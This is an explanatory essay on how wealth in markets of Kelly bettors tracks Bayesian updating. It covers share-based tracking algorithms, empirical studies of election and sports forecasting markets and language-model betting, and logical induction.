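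Bousquet and Warmuth's bound counts the timing of each switch twice, so it improves on the fixed-share bound only when there are many traders and old leaders return often. Suppose two traders out of a million alternate as the best, with 20 switches in 1,000 rounds. The fixed-share bound is then 388 nats, and Bousquet and Warmuth's is 245.

In *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization*, Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2026) ask whether this saving extends from a list of experts to a continuous space of decisions described by d numbers. One can cover the space with a fine grid, treat each grid point as an expert and run Bousquet and Warmuth's algorithm. For a fixed number of returning decisions, this gives a regret of order d + k, up to logarithms, but the grid needs exponentially many points. Known fast algorithms have a regret of order d × k. Assos and colleagues prove that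 no fast algorithm can achieve d + k, even if the best decision alternates between only two points, assuming a standard conjecture about how hard it is to detect hidden structure in random networks. A market with one trader per grid point would have the d + k guarantee, but nobody could simulate it efficiently.

Herbster and Warmuth also proposed variable share, in which experts pass on more weight when they forecast badly. If losses never exceed 1 in a round, the extra loss depends on the best sequence's total loss instead of the number of rounds, so a long stretch of perfect forecasts adds nothing to it. Koolen and de Rooij note that this method can have infinite regret under log loss. Suppose Gail is certain of heads and Hal is certain of tails. After one head, Hal has nothing, and Gail passes nothing on because her loss is zero. The market then prices tails at zero, so if the next toss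 is tails, the market's loss is infinite. Under fixed share at 1 per cent, Hal would have had a hundredth of the wealth, and the loss would have been 4.6 nats.

When the truth changes gradually, Koolen and de Rooij suggest passing wealth mainly to traders whose beliefs are close to the giver's. In the evolutionary version of the equation, the transfer acts as mutation, and small mutations suit an environment that changes slowly. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) uses a learned policy to set both the transfer rate and the recipients after each round. Its main example uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models.

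The methods above all try to match a sequence of single traders. Orseau and colleagues adapted Soft-Bayes, the algorithm that matches a market of fractional Kelly bettors, to compete with a sequence of fixed mixtures of traders. Its learning rate falls over time, and whenever the rate falls by some percentage, the same percentage of each trader's weight returns to the starting distribution. If the rate is proportional to 1/√t, this transfer is about 0.5 per cent in round 100 and 0.005 per cent in round 10,000. The guarantee is weak. With two traders, 10,000 rounds and one change of mixture, it allows a loss about 3,000 nats greater than that of the best such sequence, while a constant forecast of 0.5 on a yes-or-no event loses only 6,931 nats in total.

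An investor can use the same algorithms to manage her money, as in the switching portfolios that Yoram Singer studied in 1998. Koolen and de Rooij explain that she can replace each expert's probability with the factor by which a share's price grew that day, and divide her money according to the weights. Every regret bound carries over to the logarithm of her wealth. But with 10 shares, 1,000 trading days and 3 switches, the bound of 29 nats guarantees her only one part in five trillion of what the best sequence of shares would have earned.

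### Would traders accept the transfer?

A computer program that combines forecasts can move weight between experts freely because the experts don't own the weight, but human traders own their wealth and would notice a tax on it. During the long run of heads, Gail wins about a dollar from Hal on every toss, and the transfer gives it back to him. She would prefer a market without the transfer. So would Hal at the start, since each of them is sure that their own probability is right and will stay right. The transfer helps the price adjust if the best trader changes, which benefits people who use the price as a forecast but don't know which trader to trust. Those people may have to pay the traders to take part.

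The tax alone would not change how a Kelly bettor bets. It multiplies her wealth by the same factor after every outcome, which only subtracts a constant from its logarithm. The dividend does change her bets, because she receives it even if she loses everything. Suppose her wealth is W, the tax rate is τ, and she will receive a dividend of d dollars after the next round. To maximise the expected logarithm of what she will have then, she should bet as if her wealth were W + d/(1 − τ). In terms of beliefs, she bets like a Kelly bettor who replaces her probability p with

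p + r × (p − m), where m is the price and r = d/((1 − τ) × W).

This is the reverse of fractional Kelly betting, because she moves her belief away from the price instead of towards it. The poorer she is, the more she moves it.

When Gail and Hal have 50 dollars each, the dividend is one dollar and r is only 0.02, so Hal bets on tails as if his belief were 0.908 instead of 0.9. After the long run of heads, he has 1.12 dollars and the price of tails is 10.9 cents. A Kelly bettor would stake 1.00 dollar on tails. Because Hal counts on the dividend, he would like to stake 1.90 dollars, which is more than he has, so he stakes everything. If he loses, the dividend still gives him a dollar for the next round. A trader who also counts on the dividends of later rounds has reason to stake even more.

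Traders' wealth then follows Bayes' rule for these exaggerated beliefs rather than their real ones. The equivalence with a hidden Markov model is exact only if traders ignore the dividend. The price distortion can be small, because the traders who exaggerate most have the least money. Hal's gamble, for example, raises the price of tails only from 10.9 to 11.0 cents.

Fraud could do more damage. If every account receives an equal dividend, Gail can open nine accounts and collect nine tenths of the pool. Hal's dividend falls from a dollar to 20 cents, and the market loses most of its ability to recover. The organiser must therefore know who owns each account, or pay dividends to distinct forecasting methods rather than people.

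#### Inheritance and new money

The incentive to gamble disappears if the money goes to someone new. Suppose many traders share each belief, and in every round a small fraction α of them retire, leaving their wealth to heirs who pick one of the other beliefs at random. The total wealth behind each belief then follows the fixed-share update. No trader receives a dividend, so each one bets the ordinary Kelly stake. She does so even if she cares about her heir, as long as she values the heir's wealth logarithmically too.

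New traders who bring outside money can have the same effect without taxing anyone. If newcomers add about 1 per cent to the total each round and spread it equally over the beliefs, every existing share shrinks by about 1 per cent, and beliefs that held little wealth regain some. But newcomers may prefer whichever belief has recently done well, in which case their money makes the current leader richer and does little to help the market shift when the best trader changes.

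A market can also follow a changing best trader if some money is held back for later rounds. In learning theory, a sleeping expert is one who abstains in some rounds, which in a market means holding cash. Suppose each of 10 traders divides her money equally among 1,000 accounts, one for each of 1,000 rounds, and each account stays in cash until its round. Until then, the account holds 1 in 10,000 of the total wealth. From that round on, its share can grow by a factor of at most 10,000, so over any stretch that begins there, the market's log loss exceeds the account's by at most ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. If the best trader changes three times, the rounds divide into four stretches and the total regret is at most 37 nats, compared with 29 under fixed share.

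Nobody redistributes money in this market, but most of it is idle at first. Hal thinks tails is likely on every toss, so he would never choose to wait. The idle money would have to come from people who don't yet have an opinion.

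## Do real and simulated markets behave this way?

The link between wealth and Bayes' rule is a theorem, so experiments and market data can only show whether people and computer programs bet as it assumes, and what happens when they don't. A direct test would follow the same traders through many bets and record both their beliefs and their total wealth. None of the studies below does this. The simulations make every trader a Kelly bettor, the laboratory experiment measured beliefs but gave everyone fresh money each round, and the exchange records contain trades but no beliefs.

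### Forecasting models that bet against each other

A forecasting model may revise the home team's chance of winning hundreds of times during a basketball game, but all those forecasts must be judged by a single result. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) proposes treating each model as a Kelly bettor. The models bet against one another and trade again whenever their forecasts change, and each model's share of the money serves as its credibility.

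A bettor who already holds securities values them at the new price, then divides that value among the outcomes in proportion to her current beliefs, as if it were cash. The price is still the wealth-weighted average of the beliefs, but wealth now depends on the price, so Beuoy solves for both together.

In his example, Bob and Alice start with 50 dollars each and forecast a game at the start of every quarter.

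| Quarter | Bob's forecast of a home win | Alice's forecast | Price | Bob's wealth at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 65% | 50.00 dollars |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 45.05 dollars |
| 3 | 50% | 80% | 66% | 45.05 dollars |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40.55 dollars |

Bob's first bet would leave him with 61.54 dollars after a home win and 28.57 after a loss. When the price falls to 50 per cent, his holdings are worth the average of these amounts, 45.05 dollars. In Bayesian terms, his credibility is now the average of his two possible posteriors, weighted by the new probabilities of a win and a loss. He loses another 4.50 dollars when Alice moves to 80 per cent a quarter before he does, which leaves him with about 41 per cent of the money.

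The home team wins. Bob and Alice have the same average log loss and the same average Brier score (the squared error of a forecast), since each gave two forecasts of 80 per cent and two of 50. Alice does better under Beuoy's method because she reached each new forecast first. But once they agree in the fourth quarter, they have no bets left, so Bob would finish with 40.55 dollars even if the home team lost. He would still have paid Alice if her move to 80 per cent had been a mistake that he copied.

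Beuoy tested the method on a simulated game in which the first side to reach 100 points wins, provided it leads by two. One model used the true chance of winning each point and the other was wrong in some way. The table shows how often each measure ranked the correct model higher over 10,000 games.

| The wrong model | Kelly bankroll | Average log loss | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes 53% a point when the truth is 50% | 55.1% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
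| Assumes 50% a point when the truth is 53% | 76.3% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Gives the last ten points too much weight | 96.0% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| Follows a variable with no predictive value | 74.4% | 57.6% | 58.3% |

The first two rows average 65.7 per cent for the bankroll and 65.2 for log loss, so neither has a real advantage there. By a rough calculation, no method could average much above 66 per cent on these two cases, even if it used every point played. The bankroll does much better against the two volatile models, which lose money each time they overreact and then reverse their bets.

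Beuoy also ran series of games for 110 pairs of models with different point probabilities, carrying the bankrolls over between games. After one game, the bankroll was the most accurate measure for 50 pairs, and another score was the most accurate for 46. After five games, the bankroll was the most accurate for 98 pairs and another score for 11. After fifty games, the bankroll was the most accurate for 61 pairs and another score for 2, and the other 47 pairs were tied.

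These results support Kelly betting as a way to score forecasts, but it can take a long time to tell real models apart. Beuoy let his basketball model bet against FiveThirtyEight's through the 84 games of the 2023 NBA playoffs. FiveThirtyEight's model finished with about 64 per cent of the money, or odds of less than 2 to 1 in its favour. One last-second basket raised its share from 47 to 69 per cent, because it had given the eventual winners a 19 per cent chance just before the shot and Beuoy's model had given them 5 per cent.

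### Election models against market prices

In *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025) gave each of three election models a virtual trader with a budget and an attitude to risk. The traders bet on the models' behalf at the prices on Polymarket, a large cryptocurrency-based prediction market. The models came from FiveThirtyEight, *The Economist* and Silver Bulletin. The contracts covered the American presidency, the popular vote, fifteen competitive states, eleven Senate races and thirteen House races in 2024.

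No model beat the market on who would win the presidency, but some beat it convincingly in less visible races. The ranking of the models stayed the same over a wide range of attitudes to risk. Sethi and colleagues prefer this test to an average Brier score, which can reward a flawed model for a predictable swing that happens to be towards the eventual winner.

Gelman (2025), in a blog post also titled *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, notes that all these races belong to a single national election, so in one sense the sample size is one. He worked on *The Economist*'s model and thinks a different modelling choice could have changed its result. He adds that traders read the published forecasts, so market prices already contain some of the models' information.

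In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) ran a simpler test with prices from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. For each of three models, an imaginary trader bought one contract a day on whichever side the model favoured. In the presidential race, these traders lost between 92 and 100 cents per dollar.

The models lost by so much mostly because the same bet was repeated. In the final month they gave Donald Trump a chance of about 50 per cent, while Kalshi's price averaged about 57 per cent, and Trump won. A Kelly bettor who believed 50 per cent and bet once at that price would have staked about 12 per cent of her wealth on Kamala Harris and lost it. The result multiplies the odds favouring the models over the market by only 0.88.

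In 24 House districts, a trader who followed FiveThirtyEight would have gained 58 cents per dollar. Those contracts traded for six days and drew only $236,000. Crane and Strumpf think the low volume weakened the incentive to correct prices, though they acknowledge the sample is too small to rule out chance.

### Do prices match average beliefs in the laboratory?

Mantovani and Filippin (2026), in *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?*, ran markets in which they knew what the traders believed. They put 440 people in groups of 11 for twelve rounds. In each round, a computer chose one of four urns, containing 47, 49, 51 or 53 blue marbles out of 100. A security paid out if most of the marbles were blue. Each trader privately received a different estimate of the number of blue marbles, off by at most five, and reported her beliefs before and after trading.

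Half the groups used a call auction, which collects sealed orders and carries them all out at one price. The others used a double auction, where people trade continuously and see every price. Mantovani and Filippin expected call auction prices to match average beliefs better, because traders can't learn from prices while placing their orders.

They found the opposite. Closing prices in the double auction did not differ significantly from the average belief a Bayesian would calculate from the private estimates, while prices in the call auction stayed closer to 50 per cent. The traders' stated beliefs before trading were nearly correct in both auctions, so the difference came from how they bet, with traders in the call auction placing orders as if they knew less than they did.

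Risk aversion affected prices less than theory predicts. Mantovani and Filippin measured it beforehand and sorted people into more and less cautious groups, with average gammas of 1.41 and 0.23. For the urns with 47 and 53 blue marbles, prices in the two kinds of group were predicted to differ by about 15 percentage points. The differences were at most about 4 points, sometimes in the wrong direction, and statistically insignificant. The experiment could reliably detect only large effects, such as the predicted 15 points.

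People also traded too little. Groups traded an average of between 33 and 46 securities for those two urns, while the usual Kelly formula gives about 56. Traders staked more when their beliefs were further from the price, as Kelly bettors do, but the correlation was only 0.16 in the call auction. The double auction therefore supports the pricing half of the equivalence but doesn't show that its traders were Kelly bettors. The experiment can't test the other half because everyone started each round with the same amount of money.

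### Do AI models stake like Kelly bettors?

In *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), language models bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The models could build forecasting programs from historical data, and their score was the change in the logarithm of their bankroll, which Kelly's rule maximises. The bookmakers' odds included a margin of about 5.3 per cent.

Every model lost money on average over five runs. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8 per cent. Several models went broke in some runs, and only 3 of 25 runs ended in profit. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

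A Kelly bettor who can't beat the odds stakes as little as possible. The rules required at least one bet on each of about 120 matchdays but allowed bets of a penny. A model that bet one penny each matchday could have lost at most about 0.5 per cent of its starting bankroll of 220 pounds. The models therefore bet as if they could beat the odds, though most couldn't. Grady and colleagues found that the models allowed too little for errors in their estimates. We can't tell from the losses alone whether a model miscalculated its stakes or calculated them correctly from bad probabilities.

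### Who ends up with the money?

If real markets behave as the theorem describes, money should move towards traders whose forecasts are better than the price. Crane and Strumpf took anonymised records of Kalshi's election trading from the month before the 2024 vote and grouped the traders by how often they traded.

| Number of trades | Share of users | Share of volume | Return per dollar traded | Win rate implied by prices paid | Actual win rate |
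|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% | 43.8% | 27.5% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% | 48.9% | 54.9% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% | 48.8% | 51.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% | 51.0% | 55.6% |
| Over 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% | 51.8% | 50.8% |

The most active traders made money and the least active lost it. But the most active traders' purchases won slightly less often than their prices implied, while the three middle groups lost money even though their purchases won more often than implied. The columns aren't fully comparable, because the returns cover all election contracts and subtract fees, while the win rates count every purchase of the two main presidential contracts equally. Still, the most active group doesn't seem to have profited by better forecasting who would win. Most of its money belonged to people who held both sides of a contract and traded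 on price movements.

Crane and Strumpf add that one election isn't enough to separate skill from luck among traders who mostly bet on one side. Traders who lost their first bet may also have stopped trading, which would make frequent traders look better than they are.

Polymarket's records cover far more events. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) analysed 588 million trades worth 67 billion dollars. Among users who made money, the top 1 per cent took 76.5 per cent of the profits. Successful traders tended to post offers and wait for others to accept them, while unsuccessful traders tended to accept existing offers. Good performance persisted modestly from month to month, but Akey and colleagues warn that this may be due to which traders stayed in the sample.

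Roberto Gómez-Cram and three co-authors found stronger evidence of skill by comparing the directions of real trades with random ones across 1.72 million Polymarket accounts. LeCompte, in *Wisdom of a Few?*, reports that they classed 3.1 per cent of accounts as skilled, and that 44 per cent of these remained skilled in data not used to select them. Far fewer should have done so if the classification reflected only luck. Skilled traders and market makers, who continually offer to buy and sell, together took over 30 per cent of profits.

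Concentrated profits don't by themselves show that wealth follows accuracy. If 1 per cent of traders held three quarters of the money and everyone earned the same return, that 1 per cent would also take three quarters of the profits. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that the top 1 per cent of Polymarket wallets account for 79.2 per cent of financial participation. This figure measures money traded, so it counts the same money again each time someone buys or sells with it. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that one person may use several wallets and several people may share one.

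Exchange records also omit what traders own elsewhere, so we can't tell from them whether stakes rise in proportion to wealth. Many stakes are probably much smaller than the Kelly rule would suggest. According to The Edge Singapore, almost half of the two million Polymarket wallets active since early 2025 had gained or lost less than 10 dollars. A Kelly bettor with 10,000 dollars who thinks an event has a 60 per cent chance would stake 2,000 dollars on it at a price of 50 cents.

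### Which way do the departures push the price?

**Fees** keep prices away from 0 and 1. Crane and Strumpf describe an earlier study of PredictIt, an exchange with high fees and low betting limits. It found that a trader who followed FiveThirtyEight's forecasts in 2020 could profit only on nearly certain contracts, because the exchange's rules held their prices below a dollar. Waiting for a payout has a similar effect. A reader of Gelman's post explains that Polymarket could give a 3 per cent chance that Jesus Christ would return in 2025 because anyone betting against it had to lock up 97 cents until the end of the year. The other 3 cents were in effect interest.

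**Position limits** move the price towards the side with more traders, even if the other side has more money. Suppose Ann has 900 dollars and thinks an event has a probability of 0.6, while Ben has 100 dollars and thinks it is 0.1. If both bet by the Kelly rule, the price is 0.55. If the exchange limits each of them to 50 dollars, both bet the full 50 and the price falls to 0.50. It would still be 0.50 if Ann had a million dollars. PredictIt limits each trader to 850 dollars per contract. In the last month of the 2024 campaign, its price for Trump averaged 53 per cent, against 57 to 60 on markets without such limits. PredictIt's fees and traders were also different, so the limit may not be the only reason for the gap.

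**New deposits** move the price towards the newcomers' beliefs, whatever their record. Daily purchases on Kalshi's election markets grew from 0.3 million dollars on 4 October to 114 million on election day. These were Kalshi's first election contracts, so no trader's wealth could reflect past success in them. One Polymarket trader built a position on Trump reported at more than 30 million dollars. Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 2.4 points above Kalshi's, though Crane and Strumpf don't estimate how much of the gap he caused.

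**Small stakes** don't change the price if everyone bets the same fraction of the Kelly amount. If people instead bet a similar sum whatever their wealth or confidence, this has the same effect as a position limit, and the price depends on the number of people on each side. Mistakes also last longer when little money is available to correct them. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) describes an experiment on Manifold, a play-money site, in which random trades affected prices for weeks. The effect was larger in markets with fewer traders.

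**Learning from prices** moves traders' beliefs towards the current price, whether or not it is right. In Mantovani and Filippin's double auction, traders whose private estimate ruled out a blue majority gave it a 4 per cent chance before trading and 13 per cent afterwards. Disagreement shrank by about a fifth to a quarter, and the average trader's beliefs ended up further from the truth. Even if the price does not change, the traders who were right have less reason to bet against it.

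## Does logical induction update wealth like a Bayesian?

Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The probabilities are prices in a simulated market whose traders are computer programs. A program that keeps losing money loses influence, much as a wrong hypothesis does under Bayes' rule. But the programs don't have to forecast everything or bet by Kelly's rule, and their wealth doesn't follow a posterior.

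### Uncertainty about mathematics

Few people know whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. They could find out by calculating it, without any new evidence. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and a statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. Anyone certain of the axioms must therefore already be certain of the digit.

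*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a weaker standard for reasoners with limited computing power, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents it as one answer to the problem. Each statement has a security that pays one dollar if the statement is true. Every day the reasoner posts prices and must buy or sell at them. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds to the list of known theorems. On day n, for example, it might add every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

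The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market, which means making unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can choose its orders for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Since many statements may never be settled, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every possible "world", which labels each statement true or false. A world counts if it is consistent with the theorems published so far and with the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, over all days and all such worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit.

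Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a program buys one security a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the program has risked at most 50 dollars. From then on it gains 50 cents a day without risk, so it exploits the market.

The same reasoning shows that prices must reflect patterns before the proofs are found. Suppose a quick method writes down one new theorem a day, but the proofs take longer and longer to find. A program could buy the latest theorem whenever its price was below 90 cents, wait for the proof, and repeat. It would make at least 10 cents each time, so the price can't be below 90 cents on infinitely many days. The argument works for any threshold below a dollar, so the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to one dollar, however long its proof. If no efficient method can predict the late digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" tends to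 10 cents.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can produce such prices. Their algorithm goes through a list of all efficient traders, adding one each day. Each trader supplies a formula that gives the size of its order at every possible set of prices.

A subroutine called the Budgeter limits each program's losses. Suppose a program has a budget of 10 dollars, and in some possible world its holdings are worth 8 dollars less than it paid, which leaves it 2 dollars in that world. If its next order could lose another 6 dollars there, the Budgeter cuts the order to a third. Once a program has used up its budget in some possible world, the Budgeter stops it from trading. Since nobody knows in advance how much a successful trader must risk, the algorithm runs copies of each program with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars, 3 dollars and so on.

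The next subroutine, the TradingFirm, adds the copies' orders together, giving each copy a weight that halves with every step down the list of programs and with every extra dollar of budget. With these weights, the firm can lose at most 2 dollars. If any program could exploit the market, one of its copies would make unlimited profits, and so would the firm, because the other copies' losses are limited. The algorithm therefore only has to find prices that keep the firm from making unlimited profits.

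The MarketMaker sets the prices. Suppose the firm has two programs that trade one statement. At a price of p dollars, after weighting, the first orders 0.9 − p securities and the second orders half of 0.3 − p, where negative numbers mean sales. Their orders cancel at p = 0.7, a weighted average of 0.9 and 0.3. If the firm would buy at every price, the MarketMaker would charge one dollar, and the firm could not gain. If the firm would sell at every price, the MarketMaker would pay nothing.

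With many statements, the price of one can affect the orders for another. To handle this, *Logical Induction* uses a rule that raises each price by the number of securities the firm wants to buy and lowers it by the number it wants to sell, keeping the price between 0 and 1. If the orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only at one dollar and sells only at zero, so it can't profit in any world. A computer then tries sets of rational prices near these until it finds one at which the firm can gain at most 1/2^n dollars on day n, which keeps the firm's total gain from ever exceeding one dollar.

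The orders must be continuous because some statements refer to their own prices. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its price on a given day is below 50 cents. A program that bought it below 50 cents and sold it otherwise would profit at every price. A continuous order must pass through zero somewhere between buying and selling, and the MarketMaker can set the price there. For a sequence of such statements, one for each day, the prices tend to 50 cents.

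#### Defensive forecasting

*Defensive forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) had used a similar argument for ordinary events. In it, a forecaster plays against a sceptic who bets against each forecast. The sceptic must first reveal how many securities he would buy at each price, and this number must vary continuously with the price. If he would buy none at some price, the forecaster chooses that price. If he would always buy, she forecasts 1, and if he would always sell, she forecasts 0. The sceptic's capital therefore never grows, whatever the outcome.

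*Predictions as statements and decisions* extends this result to many other kinds of outcome and credits the first version of it to Akimichi Takemura in 2004. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) traces the basic idea back to Leonid Levin and notes that Sham Kakade and Dean Foster also rediscovered it. If the sceptic represents a statistical test, the forecasts pass that test on every sequence of outcomes. In logical induction, the TradingFirm takes the sceptic's place and combines all efficient tests into one.

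### How does it differ from a market of Kelly bettors?

Garrabrant and colleagues note that their market closely resembles the one Beygelzimer and colleagues studied. But the natural Bayesian comparison is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s for predicting sequences. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that make predictions, and each extra bit of length halves a program's prior probability. We can describe it as a market of Kelly bettors in which every program is a trader and shorter programs start with more money. By the ln(1/w) bound on regret, its total log loss exceeds that of any 100-bit program by at most about 69 nats. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, whereas logical induction is computable but extremely slow.

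| | Solomonoff induction as a Kelly market | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| A trader must supply | A probability for every next outcome | Orders for any statements it chooses |
| Size of its bets | Set by Kelly's rule | Any continuous formula, within its budget |
| Starting weight | Its prior probability | Its weight in the TradingFirm, which never changes |
| Effect of a win | Multiplies its wealth by belief/price | Adds dollars to what it can afford to lose |
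| Price | Average belief, weighted by wealth | Any price at which the firm can gain almost nothing |

The fixed weights are the clearest departure from Bayes' rule. When a Kelly bettor wins, she automatically stakes more in the next round, so the price moves towards her belief. In logical induction, a win allows a program to place larger orders but doesn't automatically enlarge them. A program that always buys one security therefore has no more influence after a thousand wins than at the start.

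A program can also make money without predicting which statements are true. Suppose securities on one statement cost 20 cents each, securities on another cost 30 cents each, and a program buys ten of each for 5 dollars. If a proof then shows that at least one of the statements is true, the holdings are worth at least 10 dollars, so the program has gained at least 5 dollars even if nobody ever finds out which statement is true. Traders like this one push the prices towards consistency. In the limit the prices obey the laws of probability, although they may not on any particular day.

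### A pattern that a Bayesian can miss

A program in logical induction can specialise in a few statements, while a Bayesian hypothesis must give a probability to everything that happens. Suppose two Kelly bettors, Ida and Jon, bet on a sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 1. Ida is certain of this pattern but gives each value of the odd-numbered bits a probability of 0.5. Jon knows every odd-numbered bit in advance but treats the even-numbered bits as coin tosses. They start with 50 dollars each.

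The first bit is odd-numbered. Jon is right, so he now has 66.67 dollars and Ida has 33.33. The price of a 1 on the second bit is therefore only 67 cents. When the 1 appears, Ida wins back what she lost, and they have 50 dollars each again. This cycle repeats forever. After a million even-numbered bits, all of them 1, the market price still implies a two-thirds chance that the next even-numbered bit will be 1.

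Jon can make the market's prices worse if he predicts most of the even bits correctly. Suppose he is certain of a 1 on three even bits out of four but gives it a probability of only 0.1 on the fourth. Over every eight bits, the four odd bits multiply his wealth relative to Ida's by 16, and his one bad forecast divides it by 10. He ends up with almost all the money, and the price of a 1 on every fourth even bit falls towards 10 cents. This doesn't violate the regret bound, since the market's total log loss stays close to Jon's, which is lower than Ida's because he knows the odd bits.

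In logical induction, a specialist could ignore the odd bits and bet only on the even ones, buying a contract that pays $1 if the bit is 1 whenever the contract costs less than 90 cents. She would gain at least 10 cents every time, so the price can't stay that low.

Kelly bettors can also solve the problem if one of them may abstain. Suppose a third trader, a sleeping expert, starts with 1 per cent of the wealth, holds cash during the odd bits and bets all her wealth on a 1 at each even bit. The regret bound limits the market's total log loss on the even bits to ln 100, or 4.6 nats, so the price of a bet on 1 for those bits must tend to one dollar. The advantage in this example comes from her freedom to abstain.

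The example also doesn't show that Solomonoff induction fails. A Bayesian who added the hypothesis "Jon is right about the odd bits and Ida about the even ones" would quickly learn the pattern, and Solomonoff's list contains every such combination of its own programs. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that one version of Solomonoff induction learns simple regularities of this kind even when the other bits are unpredictable. The failure occurs when every hypothesis in a Bayesian mixture is wrong somewhere and the mixture lacks the right combination.

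### Does wealth measure truth?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has proposed treating the traders in logical induction as scientific theories and their wealth as something like a degree of truth. In his view, Bayesian reasoning works well only in simple domains, where the true hypothesis is already among those being considered. Scientists usually have to invent theories, and no theory predicts everything. The law of conservation of energy, for instance, implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. A trader can be limited in the same way, since it doesn't have to bet on most of the claims in the market.

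Ngo's comparison also fits the way scientists value successful predictions. A program in logical induction can earn money only on statements that it trades after joining the market, so it gets no credit for explaining what everyone already knew. A Bayesian gives a new hypothesis full credit for old evidence and relies on the prior to penalise hypotheses tailored to fit it. Scientists do something in between, giving a theory some credit for explaining old evidence but more for a prediction that comes true. To do the same, Ngo's proposal would need some way for a program that joins late to earn credit for old evidence, which he considers an unsolved problem.

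He also identified the main difficulty, which is that one trader can gain wealth only at another's expense. If the money behind a mostly true theory were split equally among a hundred slightly different versions of it, each version would be as true as the original but have a hundredth of the wealth. A Kelly bettor also gains nothing by agreeing with the price, even when the price is right, so her wealth depends on how often she was right when the market was wrong.

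A Bayesian posterior is rivalrous in the same way, but this isn't a problem because the hypotheses are mutually exclusive and the posterior measures the probability that each one is exactly right. Degrees of truth need not add up to one, so a single trader's wealth is a poor measure of them. Ngo suggests a less rivalrous use, in which a theory's degree of truth would determine how much we rely on it instead of on habit or tradition.

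One objection to Ngo's proposal is that the budgets in logical induction are arbitrary. The proof works for any order of the list, so a program's weight may reflect only its position. The algorithm also must run every program on its list each day and never rules one out. When the copy with a 5-dollar budget stops trading, the copy with a 6-dollar budget continues. The starting weights are arbitrary, but a Bayesian's prior can be just as arbitrary, and evidence can still make the posterior meaningful. The bigger problem for Ngo's proposal is that the weights are fixed, so success doesn't give a program more influence unless it chooses to trade more.

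#### An auction for advice

The same critic thought Ngo's reading fits another theory better. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) studies an agent who makes a long series of decisions. For example, the agent might choose between a guaranteed 60 cents and a security that pays a dollar if some remote binary digit of π is 1. Each hypothesis consists of a recommended option and a promised reward between 0 and 1.

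The agent holds an auction among the hypotheses for every decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

Suppose a hypothesis starts with $2 and promises 90 cents for betting on the digits, which pays only 50 cents on average. A rival promises 60 cents for the certain option. If we count every reward from the digits as 50 cents, the first hypothesis wins four auctions and its wealth falls to $1.60, $1.20, $0.80 and then $0.50. It can't bid more than its wealth, so the rival wins the next auction and the agent takes the certain 60 cents.

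The auction gives every hypothesis a small allowance in each round, so that the agent will eventually test even bankrupt ones again. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. The total paid out per round shrinks towards zero, but the total each hypothesis receives over time grows without limit.

The allowance also limits how far the agent can overestimate her rewards. The hypotheses' total wealth equals the total allowance plus total rewards minus total winning bids. No hypothesis can spend more than it has, so the winning bids exceed the rewards by at most the total allowance. Over 10,000 rounds the total allowance is about 16, an average of 0.0016 a round.

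Such a small allowance makes retesting very slow. If the tenth hypothesis has no money, it needs about 6 × 10^25 rounds to accumulate enough to outbid a rival that bids 60 cents. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) would reduce this to about 940 rounds, but the agent could then overestimate her rewards by an average of up to 0.033 per round over the first 10,000 rounds.

Success increases a hypothesis's influence here, at least until the hypothesis can afford to bid everything it promises. But wealth still doesn't measure truth, since a rival that promises 60 cents and delivers 60 cents never gets richer by winning, however good its advice. Apart from the allowance, a hypothesis's wealth is the amount by which the rewards have exceeded its bids. Gains and losses are added to its wealth, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies, so its wealth doesn't follow a posterior either.

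### How soon do the guarantees apply?

The criterion for logical induction concerns only what happens in the long run. If someone replaced the prices with random numbers for the first million days, the sequence would still satisfy the criterion, because no trader can make an infinite profit in a million days. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees have poor convergence bounds and call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises the related concern that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need.

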